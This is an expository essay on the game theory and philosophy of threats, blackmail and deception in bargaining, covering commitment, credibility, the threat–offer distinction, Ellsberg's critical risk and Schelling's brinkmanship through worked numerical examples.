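# Blackmail and deception in bargaining: when threats and lies work, and why norms forbid them

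## Bargaining, disagreement and commitment: the basic ideas

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle its terms. A buyer and a seller bargain over the price of a house, a union and an employer over wages, and two governments over a border. The parties want an agreement but prefer different terms. To improve its share, a party may make a better offer, but it may also threaten harm unless the other side gives way, or misstate what it wants, knows or intends to do. Law and ordinary morality forbid some of these moves, such as blackmail and fraud, and tolerate others, such as a strike threat or a buyer's false claim that he cannot pay more.

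Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, supplies most of the vocabulary for explaining when threats and lies work. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect from a deal. He ruled out threats by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, and lies by assuming that each has full knowledge of the other's preferences. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, dropped both assumptions and wrote about the tactics that people actually use on one another.

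### What a deal is worth

A payoff is a number that expresses how much a party values an outcome, counting everything the party cares about, including pride and spite as well as money. Nash built these numbers from choices between gambles. If an outcome is worth 5 to someone, that person values it the same as a coin toss between an outcome worth 0 and one worth 10. Because the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, one person's 5 is not comparable with another's unless both happen to be measured in a common unit such as dollars.

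In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while the book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill, so if they swap them, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. If Bill instead hands over everything except the box, and Jack everything except the hat, they both do better, with Bill gaining 12 and Jack gaining 5.

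The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties get if bargaining ends without a deal. Here each would keep his own things, and Nash gives that outcome the value zero for both, so the figures above are gains over having no deal. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, restates the problem as the set of payoff pairs that some agreement could produce and the disagreement point, which he calls the "status quo". The disagreement point matters because no sensible party accepts less than it would get by walking away.

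None of this determines which deal Bill and Jack should strike. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 for him and 4 for Jack. If he gave Jack the box as well as the ball, they would be 8 and 6. Both boys gain from every one of these deals, but none is a Pareto improvement on another, so here more for one does mean less for the other. Nash argued from a few general conditions, including equal bargaining skill, that the parties should settle where the product of their gains is largest. Of the three deals, that is the one with gains of 12 and 5, whose product is 60, against 56 for Bill's favourite and 48 for Jack's. Schelling was interested in what happens when people have no such rule to rely on. Wherever they settle inside the range, at least one of them would have accepted a little less, and if the limits are common knowledge, the other knows it. He concluded that the logic of the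 situation offers "no resting place", and that the outcome has to come from tactics.

### Predicting what the parties will do

Analysing tactics requires a way to predict behaviour. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan of what a party would do at every point where it might have to choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for using this concept. A prediction that is not an equilibrium could not be common belief among the players, because at least one player who believed it would have reason to act differently.

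In Myerson's example, two people must each decide, at the same moment, whether to be friendly or aggressive toward the other. If both are friendly, each gets 50. If both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is friendly, that person gets 0 and the aggressor gets 40. Mutual friendliness is an equilibrium because turning aggressive would cut a person's payoff from 50 to 40. Mutual aggression is also an equilibrium, since a person who turned friendly alone would drop from 20 to 0. Moving from mutual aggression to mutual friendliness would be a Pareto improvement, making both people better off, but neither can bring it about alone. An equilibrium is thus a forecast that can sustain itself, but it need not be good for anyone.

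Threats unfold over time, and backward induction is a simple method for analyzing moves made in turn. The analyst works out what the party facing the last decision would choose, takes that choice as given, and then does the same for the decision before. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), apply this method to a deliberately simplified Cuban missile crisis. Suppose the United States blockades Cuba. If Soviet ships ran the blockade, the United States would rather fight than let the challenge pass. The Soviet Union foresees this and therefore prefers not to run the blockade.

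The result of such reasoning is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of the game from some point onwards, and an equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the parties' plans form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Reinhard Selten, the economist who introduced the idea in 1965, wrote in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that it was meant to exclude plans that would be unreasonable in the unreached parts of a game. This matters for bargaining because a threat that is never carried out is a plan for an unreached part of the game.

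### A threat worked through

A man threatens to burn down his neighbour's shed unless the neighbour pays him $4,000. Losing the shed would cost the neighbour, the target, $10,000. Burning it would cost the man, the threatener, about $1,000 in trouble and risk. Play can end in four ways, with payoffs given in thousands of dollars and the threatener's first.

| Course of play | Payoffs (threatener, target) |
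|---|---|
| The threatener makes no demand | (0, 0) |
| The threatener demands 4 and the target complies | (4, −4) |
| The target resists and the threatener backs down | (0, 0) |
| The target resists and the threatener carries out the harm | (−1, −10) |

Working backward from the last move shows why the threat fails. Once the target has refused, the threatener gets 0 if it backs down and −1 if it burns the shed. Burning the shed would not get it the money, so it backs down. The target foresees this and resists, because complying would cost 4 and resisting costs nothing. The threatener therefore expects 0 whether it makes the demand or keeps quiet, even though the threatened harm is two and a half times as large as the sum demanded.

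Without Selten's refinement, the threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the threatener plans to demand the money and burn the shed if refused, and the target plans to pay on demand. Given that the target pays, the threatener gets 4, which is the most the game offers. Given the threatener's plan, the target loses 4 by paying and would lose 10 by refusing. Neither can gain by changing only its own plan, so the pair of plans is an equilibrium, even though the threatener would not choose to burn the shed if the target actually refused. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, the background paper to the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, makes the general point that Nash equilibrium requires good choices only along the path that play actually takes, so an equilibrium can depend on threats that would never be carried out.

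Now suppose that the threatener cannot back down. Before the target decides, the threatener arranges for a refusal to lead automatically to the fire, and the target knows this. This removes the third row of the table. The target now loses 4 if it complies and 10 if it refuses, so it complies. Anticipating this, the threatener expects 4 if it makes the demand and 0 if it stays silent, so it makes the demand. The payoffs are (4, −4), and the shed does not burn.

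The threatener's payoffs for paying, burning and silence are the same in both versions. The only change is that it has one option fewer, which leaves it $4,000 better off. Schelling described this paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him as a graduate student, from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory and not the book itself, and that he then saw it continually in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

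Such a step is called commitment. A party commits itself when it removes some of its own later options, or attaches a penalty to them, so that it will follow a stated course. In this game, the threatener doesn't need to remove the option of backing down entirely. If backing down cost it $2,000, say because it would lose a bet, then after a refusal it would compare −2 for backing down with −1 for burning the shed, and would burn the shed. Any penalty above $1,000 would be enough. A threat or promise is credible when the other side has good reason to believe that its maker will carry it out. Here, that depends on whether the target can see that backing down is no longer the threatener's better option.

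Commitment also works when nobody threatens to burn anything. In Schelling's best-known example, a buyer wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he is telling the truth when he says he won't go above $16,000. The seller must now accept that price or lose the sale, and will accept if he would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all. Schelling noted that the buyer gives up flexibility for nothing unless the seller can see and understand the commitment, and that it may fail if the seller can find the third party and pay them to release the buyer from the bet.

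Commitment can make a failed threat worse for both sides. Slantchev observes that a threat leaves its maker worse off only when it fails, whereas a promise does so only when it succeeds. If the target refuses, an uncommitted threatener can drop the threat. A committed one whose target has misunderstood, or has already committed to refusing, ends up with −1 and leaves the target with −10. These payoffs become the disagreement point, while the default, meaning what would have happened had the threatener made no demand, is still (0, 0). The disagreement point and the default were the same in Bill and Jack's barter, but a threat can make them differ, and much of the argument about which threats are legitimate depends on that difference.

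### What the other side does not know

So far, each party has known everything about the other's payoffs and options, but real bargainers rarely do. Private information is information that only one side has. The standard example is the worst deal a party would accept rather than walk away.

In the house example without the bet, the buyer would pay up to $20,000 and the seller would accept $15,000 or more. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but each knows only their own limit. The buyer has a reason to say that $16,000 is the most he can pay, because a seller who believes him will lower her price. The seller likewise has a reason to say that she cannot take less than $19,000. If both stick to these claims, the sale falls through, and they lose a gain of $5,000 that they could have shared. Asking for the truth does not help, because an honest answer would get the person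 who gave it a worse price. The problem extends beyond haggling. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that where the two sides' possible limits overlap and vary continuously, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile sale.

Schelling separated two senses in which the buyer could say "I will not pay more than $16,000." The buyer may be misdescribing a fact, such as his income or what the house is worth to him. Or the seller may know all the facts, and the buyer may be announcing that he has made up his mind. If the seller gives in to such an announcement, it is hard to say whether the buyer fooled her. Perhaps he would have agreed to pay more a minute later, and perhaps he did not know himself whether he would.

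Private information also changes the game of the shed. Suppose the target cannot tell whether the threatener is able to back down. A threatener who can back down now has a strong reason to bluff, or send a false signal of resolve, by saying that it cannot. This claim is easy to make, and a committed threatener would make it too, so the target learns very little from it. The target must still choose between a sure loss of 4 and a gamble on losing either 10 or nothing. A threatener who really is committed needs evidence that a bluffer could not produce.

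So threats and lies raise the same problem of belief. The party who makes a threat or a statement would often profit from being believed whether or not it is true, so we need to explain what makes it believable. That would tell us which moves succeed, but not what justifies a rule against making them. The man with the matches and the buyer with his bet both gained by limiting their own options, and both left the other party with a worse choice than before. Most people would want the law to stop the man with the matches but would at most think the buyer hard to deal with, and explaining why takes some further argument.

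## What separates a threat from an offer, a warning and a hard bargain

The man with the matches and the buyer with the bet each said what he would do if the other party agreed and what he would do if it refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that every conditional threat shares this structure with an ordinary offer. A robber who says "Your money or your life" is making a threat, but a drug company that puts the same choice to a patient who will die without its medicine may be making an offer. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how the person would have fared if nobody had approached him, and perhaps also what he had a right to.

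### The terms, tried on cases

A threat is an announcement that one will harm the target unless it complies, when doing so would also leave the threatener worse off. The man with the matches fits this definition because the fire would cost him about $1,000. Everyday usage is broader. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, counts any message that the speaker will act against the hearer's interests, even without a demand. The narrower definition suits bargaining because it covers only threats that the speaker would rather not carry out.

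Extortion is demanding a benefit with a threat that leaves the target worse off than the default, whether or not the target complies. The owner of the shed loses either way, and would have lost nothing if the man had stayed away. In law, blackmail is typically a demand backed by a threat to reveal damaging information, so a kidnapper who asks for a ransom is an extortionist but not a blackmailer. Decision theorists often call any extortion blackmail, but here the word has its legal sense.

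An offer is a proposal to make the target better off than the default if they accept and to leave them at the default if they decline. A customer who turns down a package holiday is no worse off than before the salesman rang. A hard bargain is an offer whose maker keeps most of the gain. In Schelling's house sale, the buyer's bet secures him $4,000 of the $5,000 gain. That split may be unfair, but the seller is still better off than with no sale.

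A party makes a promise when it says it will do something the other side wants, at some sacrifice to itself, if the other side complies. The salesman promises to deliver the holiday once he has the money. An extortionist also has to promise to leave the shed alone after payment and not to come back for more. A target who doubts this promise has less reason to pay, however seriously they take the threat.

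A warning reports a danger that exists whether or not the speaker mentions it. In Anderson's example, someone learns that a third party plans to beat you up if you do something, and warns you. The news puts pressure on you, but the speaker did not create the danger and may be doing you a favour.

Warnings are harder to recognise when the speaker is the person who will do the damage. In his 1969 essay on coercion, which still frames the debate, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an employer who tells the staff that the business will close if they vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the essay, separates the variants. If the employer would rather stay open and resolves to close only to sway the vote, the announcement is a threat. If the employer would prefer to close a unionised business and says so purely to inform the staff, it is a warning. The disputed variant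 is an employer who really would close but speaks up in the hope of changing the vote. Nozick compared this to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. She wants to change his behaviour, but she would fail him anyway for the same work. That seems the right line for bargaining, because the student's prospects are the same whether or not she speaks, and he is better off knowing them.

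### The same payoffs with different defaults

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on decision theory, has proposed conditions that make a game one of extortion. The threatener can leave the default alone or make a demand. The target then surrenders or resists, and if it resists, the threatener carries out the harm or relents. The game is extortion if:

- surrender is the threatener's best outcome;
- surrender is worse for the target than the default;
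- carrying out the harm is worse for the threatener than relenting, and worse than the default;
- carrying out the harm is worse for the target than the default.

The game of the shed meets all of these conditions. According to Armstrong, the last condition separates extortion from a mere threat. Negotiators constantly threaten one another, since "take it or leave it" is a threat to leave, but when one party walks out, the other is normally in the same position as before they negotiated.

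Three of the four conditions mention the default, and without it the distinction disappears. Suppose a man owns a boat that he has no use for and his neighbour values at $11,000. He asks for $5,000 and has committed himself to taking no less. Now suppose the neighbour already owns the boat, which is worth $10,000 to her. The man has $1,000, all of which he would have to spend to sink it. He demands $4,000 and has committed himself to sinking the boat if she refuses. The table shows what each ends up with, in thousands of dollars, with the man first.

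| | He sells her the boat | He threatens her boat |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | (5, 6) | (5, 6) |
| She refuses | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Default: he makes no proposal | (0, 0) | (1, 10) |

Once he has spoken, she faces the same choice in both games, between having 6 and having nothing. Nash's rule, applied to what the parties would get with and without a deal, would recommend an even split of 5.5 each in both games. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, argues that extortion generally has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, with the avoided destruction as the "gain". The games differ only in the bottom row, where the sale leaves her 6 above the default and the threat leaves her 4 below it even if she pays.

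*Duller blackmail definitions* (Armstrong, 2013) looks for a way to tell blackmail from negotiation, so that a decision-maker could resist blackmail and still negotiate. In the discussion that followed, Richard Kennaway argued that the default is a matter of fact, the state of things before anyone spoke. A shopkeeper adds an option to that state, and a blackmailer takes it away. Armstrong replied that the parties rarely agree on what that state was, especially if they have dealt with each other for years. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union took it to be that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey.

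They also disagreed about commitment. Armstrong observed that a seller who binds himself to reject low bids leaves the buyer worse off than he would otherwise be, and concluded that a hard bargain differs from extortion only in degree. Kennaway answered that the buyer is no worse off than if the negotiation had never opened. Both comparisons are correct, but they use different baselines. If the baseline is the same negotiation without the commitment, nearly every successful hard bargain looks like extortion, including Schelling's bet. To separate trade from extortion, we need a baseline with neither the proposal nor the commitment.

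### What the target expected and what it was entitled to

Nozick's account of coercion runs into this problem in another form. Simplified, it holds that one person coerces another out of doing something when the first credibly announces a consequence that makes the act less attractive and the second refrains partly to avoid that consequence. To tell threats from offers, Nozick compared the announced consequence with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This phrase can mean what we would predict (a statistical baseline) or what morality requires (a moral baseline). Kiener explains in *Coercion* that the two usually coincide, since people normally can, and should be able to, keep their wallets without being shot.

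In Nozick's best-known case, whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on whether it is compared with what the target expects or with what he is owed. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day he says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. Compared with what the slave expects, this is an offer, because refusing leaves him no worse off than usual and complying spares him a beating. Compared with what he is owed, it is a threat. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

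That gives the right answer here, but preferences are a weak foundation. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why they should matter only when the baselines differ, and proposed that they should always decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that, on this view, an electricity company would be coercing customers when it cuts off those who don't pay, because they would prefer free electricity. Relying on prediction alone also gives wrong answers. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a thief to put the goods back or she will call the police. Without her threat, he would have left with the goods. Compared with that outcome, he is worse off whatever he does, so she would count as the extortionist.

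Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* remains the standard treatment, therefore sets the baseline at what the target ought to have. Someone makes a threat by proposing to leave the target below that baseline, often by violating the target's rights, and the threat is coercive only if the target has no reasonable alternative to giving in. This account handles the slave and the shopkeeper, but it has trouble with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer may violate nobody's rights, and critics of such moralised accounts find it odd to deny that he is coercing anyone.

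David Zimmerman tried to set the baseline without moral judgments, by asking how the recipient would have fared without the proposer's interference. In his example, an employer offers a pittance to someone destitute on an island. If the employer has also been preventing people from building boats, the offer should be compared with the life the worker could have had after leaving, and by that comparison it is coercive. This account handles the employer's case well, and it implies that the baseline is not always the situation just before the proposal, because one party may have spent years creating that situation.

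Grant Lamond's *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) separates what makes something a threat from whether it is wrong. It argues that threats are prima facie impermissible, meaning there is a presumption against them, but that they are often justified all things considered. On this view, the police officer does threaten, but with good justification. Lamond's reason for the presumption, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that the threatener proposes an act "because it is unwelcome to the recipient". The encyclopedia also raises two objections. A bluffer intends no harm, and some intentions to disadvantage people seem to need no special defence, such as a plan to seat a social rival between two bores at dinner. The second objection concerns the strength of the presumption and leaves intact Lamond's description of what threateners do, which also suggests a way to detect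 them.

### Would it happen anyway?

Someone who proposes an act because the target would dislike it should lose interest once the target's reaction can no longer help them. Under the counterfactual test, an announcement is therefore a threat if the speaker would not do the harmful act when it could not influence the target, and a warning or an offer if they would. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the test in the discussion of Armstrong's post: a blackmailer who would be worse off for publishing some letters would not bother in a world where the victim ignored such threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests a similar definition of the default, as what a party would have done if it were only maximising its own utility.

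The test works well on most lawsuits. Suppose that suing costs $2,000 and winning brings $10,000. A plaintiff with a 60 per cent chance of winning expects to gain $4,000, so she would sue even a defendant who never settled, and her letter announcing the suit is a warning. A plaintiff with a 10 per cent chance expects to lose $1,000 in court, so she would sue only to get a settlement, and the same letter is a threat. The test works less well for a builder whose client owes him $500, if suing would cost him $2,000 that he could not recover. He too would sue only to get a settlement, so the test classes his letter as a threat, although he is asking for money he is owed.

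It is hard to tell whether a tariff is a threat. A government that taxes foreign steel to protect its own mills would do so even if no other country responded. A government that expects the tax to hurt its own economy, but announces it to win a concession, is making a threat. Many governments have both motives, and one that is making a threat has good reason to claim that it wants the tariff for its own sake.

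Some customers boycott a segregated shop because they can't stomach buying there, and would stay away even if the owner were never going to change. Others would rather keep shopping there and stay away only to put pressure on him. Only the second group is making a threat under the test, but few people would think worse of them for it. If the default is the shop's usual amount of business, many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement meet the conditions for extortion.

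Strikers lose their wages and would rarely walk out if the employer could not respond, so a strike notice is a threat. Whether it is extortion depends on the default. If the contract has expired and the employer has no claim on anyone's labour, a strike leaves the employer with what it would have without an agreement. The test does not settle which default is right when the two sides disagree. If management has just proposed a pay cut, for example, the union will say that the default is the established wage, and management will say that it is whatever wage keeps the company profitable.

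In a plea bargain, a prosecutor offers a lighter charge in return for a guilty plea. She is offering leniency if she would have brought the heavier charge even against a defendant who could not plead guilty, but she is making a threat if she added that charge only to frighten him. However, if no defendant could plead guilty, the courts might not have room to try every case, and she might have dropped this one. Whether the deal counts as a threat or an offer can therefore depend on whether we imagine one defendant who cannot bargain or a legal system in which nobody can, and it is unclear which we should imagine.

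The test cannot identify extortion by itself, because it picks out pressure of any kind, including the kind common in haggling that leaves nobody below the default. For example, a seller who would accept $15,000 for her house refuses an offer of $17,000 and insists on $19,000. If she could not influence the buyer, she would take the $17,000, so her refusal is a threat by this test. Yet if she carries it out, he goes home without a house, as he would have if they had never met.

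Finally, a photographer takes a picture of an adulterous couple and offers to sell it to them. If a newspaper would pay him $3,000 and he asks the couple for the same, the test treats him as an ordinary seller, because he would publish anyway. If no newspaper is interested and publishing would only bring him trouble, he is making a threat. Many people would call both cases blackmail, and we need a separate explanation for why the law forbids threats to do things that are otherwise lawful. The answer also depends on whether we start the comparison before or after he took the picture. If he took it by accident, he already had something to sell, but if he waits outside hotels because couples pay, the picture would not exist without their payments.

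The counterfactual test fails most clearly with people who enjoy doing harm. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a post on decision theory, gives the example of someone who likes blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to spare yours. He would blow it up anyway, so he passes the test, even though he is plainly extorting you. Nozick's slave owner also passes, because he beats the slave every day regardless. The test uses a statistical baseline, what that one person usually does, so it treats habitual cruelty as normal.

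The test also favours the selfish over the decent. Suppose that a passer-by will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if you pay him $1,000. Under the test, this is extortion if he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, but an offer of a service if he would have let the child drown. One commenter on the post pointed out that this gives people a reason to become cruel, so that their threats will look like offers. The commenter suggested asking whether they would have made themselves cruel if they had not expected victims to respond. This helps with deliberate changes of character, but not with someone who was always callous. Another reply raised the more basic objection that a target that cannot respond to incentives must still do something, and that the test has no definite answer until we specify what.

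### What payoffs settle and what they leave open

Once the parties agree on a default, we can calculate whether the target is worse off for having met the other party, and whether carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off. Neither calculation requires a view about rights. In the boat example, the owner would rather the man had never come, and the man would rather not spend his last $1,000 on sinking the boat.

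But the payoffs don't determine which default to use. We can choose one by prediction if people ordinarily leave each other alone and are also obliged to, as in the cases of the shed, the boat and most robberies. With the slave, the thief and the drowning child, we have to decide what someone was entitled to before we can say who is threatening whom. The builder and the boycotters do make threats, but we need a view about what people may demand, and by what means, to say whether those threats are justified.

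Anderson attributes the wrong of a threat to the power that the threatener holds over the target, which the target cannot easily escape. He rejects the natural explanation that a threat is wrong because the threatened act would be wrong. Picking a pocket is wrong, but a person who threatens to do it mostly warns the owner to guard his wallet, whereas a credible threat of a beating is a serious wrong in itself.

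A view about entitlement can rest on payoffs as well as moral intuition. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that people condemn extortion because most of them are worse off in a world that contains it, and that they accept proportionate retaliation because it helps keep others cooperative. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency looks like extortion if we assume that an egoist would by default have walked past. But the average person gains from living under that law, and the essay takes this to be why people regard it as legitimate. The relevant payoffs are those of a general rule, and the parties to a single bargain cannot work them out from their own game.

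## What makes a threat believable

The man with the matches failed because his neighbour could see that he would lose $1,000 and gain nothing by burning the shed. Most threats share this weakness, and *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a public lecture in 1959, builds a theory of coercion around it. By "blackmail" Ellsberg meant any use of threats to influence a choice, including nuclear deterrence. The threatener has to make it plausible enough that he would carry out a punishment that would also hurt him.

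### How much belief is enough

A threat can work even if the target is not certain it will be carried out. Let p be the probability the neighbour thinks there is that the man will burn the shed if she refuses. Paying costs her $4,000, while refusing costs her $10,000 with probability p, an expected loss of $10,000 × p. She therefore does better to pay if p is above 0.4. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. It equals the cost of complying divided by the cost of the punishment.

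A threatener can therefore succeed either by raising p or by lowering the threshold. He can lower the threshold by demanding less. If the neighbour puts the chance of a fire at 30 per cent, she will refuse to pay $4,000 but will pay anything below $3,000. Threatening something worse also lowers the threshold. If the man threatened her $400,000 house and still asked for $4,000, the threshold would be only 1 per cent. However, he would face many more years in prison for burning down a house, so she would find the threat harder to believe.

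Ellsberg's opening example was a December 1958 robbery in New York, in which a grey-haired woman passed a bank teller a note saying she had acid in a glass and two men in the bank. The teller gave her $3,420. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* illustrates his choice by setting the damage at 0 if he resists and nothing happens, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she throws the acid. The critical risk, above which he does better to comply, is then one in five. The true figure was probably lower, since the money belonged to the bank. Tim Harford's column *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013) adds that when police arrested the woman during a second robbery, her glass held tap water.

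All these numbers are the target's estimates, and Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail was an art. Robert Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) later made the idea of critical risk more precise, giving it a basis in equilibrium reasoning by modelling a nuclear crisis in which the two sides lack full information about each other. The model also cast doubt on the common conclusion that the side willing to run the greater risk will prevail.

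### Ellsberg's four techniques

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible:

- binding oneself irrevocably to carry it out;
- putting up a forfeit that one loses by backing down;
- making the target unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do;
- appearing to be irrational, or actually being so.

The earlier shed game illustrates the first two. An automatic fire raises p to 1, and so does any forfeit above $1,000, provided the neighbour knows about it.

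A threat can work without any commitment if its target is unsure whether carrying it out would be rational for the person making it. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is an even chance that the man hates her enough to enjoy the fire more than he would mind its consequences for himself. Then p is 0.5, and she pays. Even if he bears her no grudge, he profits because some other people would burn a shed out of spite and she cannot tell him apart from them.

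Seeming irrational can make a threat even more believable. In an example from Schelling, a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Ellsberg's own example was Hitler, whose irrationality he took to be real. Harford makes a similar point about the woman in the bank. He argues that a grandmother who tries to rob a bank with a glass of liquid has already shown that she is not quite ordinary, and that even small doubts about her rationality make her threat much more believable. But a man who might burn a shed for no good reason might also burn it after his neighbour has paid, so seeming mad can also weaken the neighbour's reason to pay.

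### Schelling's devices and the target's replies

Schelling was more interested in how people bind themselves in practice. One way is to send an agent. If a board authorises its agent to pay $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot raise the offer, which puts the seller in the same position as the buyer's bet did. An agent may also have stronger reasons to carry out a threat than the person it represents. A motorist who threatens to sue after an accident is less convincing than an insurance company, which has to follow through to protect its reputation in later cases. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) mentions military versions of both ideas. A "trip wire" across an invader's path commits the defender to respond, and proposals for "nuclear sharing" would have given control of retaliation to whoever was most resolved to carry it out.

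People can also stake their reputation. Schelling describes union leaders who want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. They tell their members that management can afford $2 and that any negotiator who fails to get it is incompetent. The leaders would then lose their positions if they settled for less, and they can truthfully tell management so. Governments do the same when they stir up public opinion before a negotiation. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008) found that in disputes over things that can be divided, such as territory, these public commitments serve as bargaining leverage. This makes them much less useful as signals of what a leader privately intends, since the leader may only be trying to get a better deal.

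Cutting off communication can also help a bargainer. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other side can only accept or refuse it. If people bargain by letter, however, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. The advantage goes to someone who is known to be unable to receive messages, since no letter can stop them from committing.

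The target can exploit a weakness in each device. It may commit itself first, or make itself hard to reach. Staking one's reputation on a demand works only if an audience can see both the original demand and the final deal, so a target may insist on secret talks. A target with many negotiations of its own can reply that it will have to give everyone whatever it gives one party. It can also give up the power to comply. After robberies like the one in New York, banks introduced locks, alarms and other systems that their staff could not override. Policies of never paying work on the same principle. Some targets can also threaten back. Harford cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who observed that a blackmail victim who is not a criminal can go to the police, and has nothing left to lose by doing so once the secret is out.

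### Threats that leave something to chance

A government's threat to deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". In his illustration, two people are in a rowing boat, and one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows. The other does not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a good reason to row. Deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster in this way is called brinkmanship.

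The critical risk explains why threatening a risk of harm can be enough. In the example of the $400,000 house and the $4,000 demand, suppose that setting fire to the house after a refusal would cost the man $100,000. A step with only a 2 per cent chance of starting the fire would cost him an expected $2,000, a fiftieth as much. It could get the same result, because it would still expose his neighbour to an expected loss of $8,000, twice the demand.

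But if they will never deal with each other again, an uncommitted man will not take even that step after a refusal, because an expected loss of $2,000 is worse than losing nothing. Leaving the outcome to chance reduces the expected loss he must commit to, but he still needs a way to commit. In international crises, some of the risk arises without anyone choosing it. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* considers two states that would not deliberately start a nuclear war over a dispute but may still be willing to fight a conventional conflict, which could escalate. The target can raise the risk as well. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, therefore treat the Cuban missile crisis as a prolonged game of chicken, with brinkmanship on both sides.

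### How small risks can extract steady payments

A threatener who expects to collect repeatedly has a reason to run the risk. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) built a formal model on this idea in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*. They started from Steven Shavell and Kathryn Spier's result that if carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener, and the threatener cannot commit to doing so, the target pays nothing, even if the two face each other forever. Once the target refuses, the threatener can punish it only by hurting itself and ending the relationship.

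Schwarz and Sonin kept everything else and changed the weapon. At each moment, the victim decides how fast to pay. The blackmailer decides whether to do nothing or to take a visible step that causes a disaster with some probability. A disaster ends the game and leaves both sides permanently worse off. If it doesn't happen, the game continues as before. The following plans then form a subgame-perfect equilibrium:

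1. The victim pays at a steady rate, and the blackmailer leaves the victim alone.
2. If the victim stops paying, the blackmailer takes the risky step and repeats it at short intervals until the payments resume.
3. If the blackmailer ever lets a missed payment pass, the victim never pays again.

The shed example shows why both sides follow these plans. Suppose the man demands instalments of $100, and all the future payments are worth $4,000 today. His risky step has a 10 per cent chance of burning down the shed. If the neighbour misses an instalment and he does nothing, he gets nothing from then on. If he takes the step, he has a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 90 per cent chance of restoring payments worth $4,000. His expected gain is $3,500, so he takes the step. Missing the instalment would save the neighbour $100 but expose her to a 10 per cent chance of a fire. The fire would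 cost her $10,000 but spare her the remaining $4,000 of payments. Her expected loss is therefore $600, which is more than the $100 she would save, so she pays.

If the step were certain to burn the shed, the man would be choosing between losing $1,000 and losing nothing, and the threat would fail again. The threat of a risky step works because the relationship will probably survive each punishment. With smaller instalments he could demand a stream worth more. At $50 a time, for example, she would still pay a stream worth $9,000. Schwarz and Sonin show that a blackmailer can use this method to take nearly everything the victim would lose in the disaster, even though the disaster would hurt both of them.

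Harm that comes in small pieces has the same effect as harm that comes with a small probability. Schwarz and Sonin's historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who fell out with the ambassador and was ordered home. D'Eon had copies of secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain, and demanded money and permission to stay. The king's government did not take the threat seriously at first, since publishing the letters would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both countries. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments of the letters and hints of more. France let d'Eon stay and paid an allowance.

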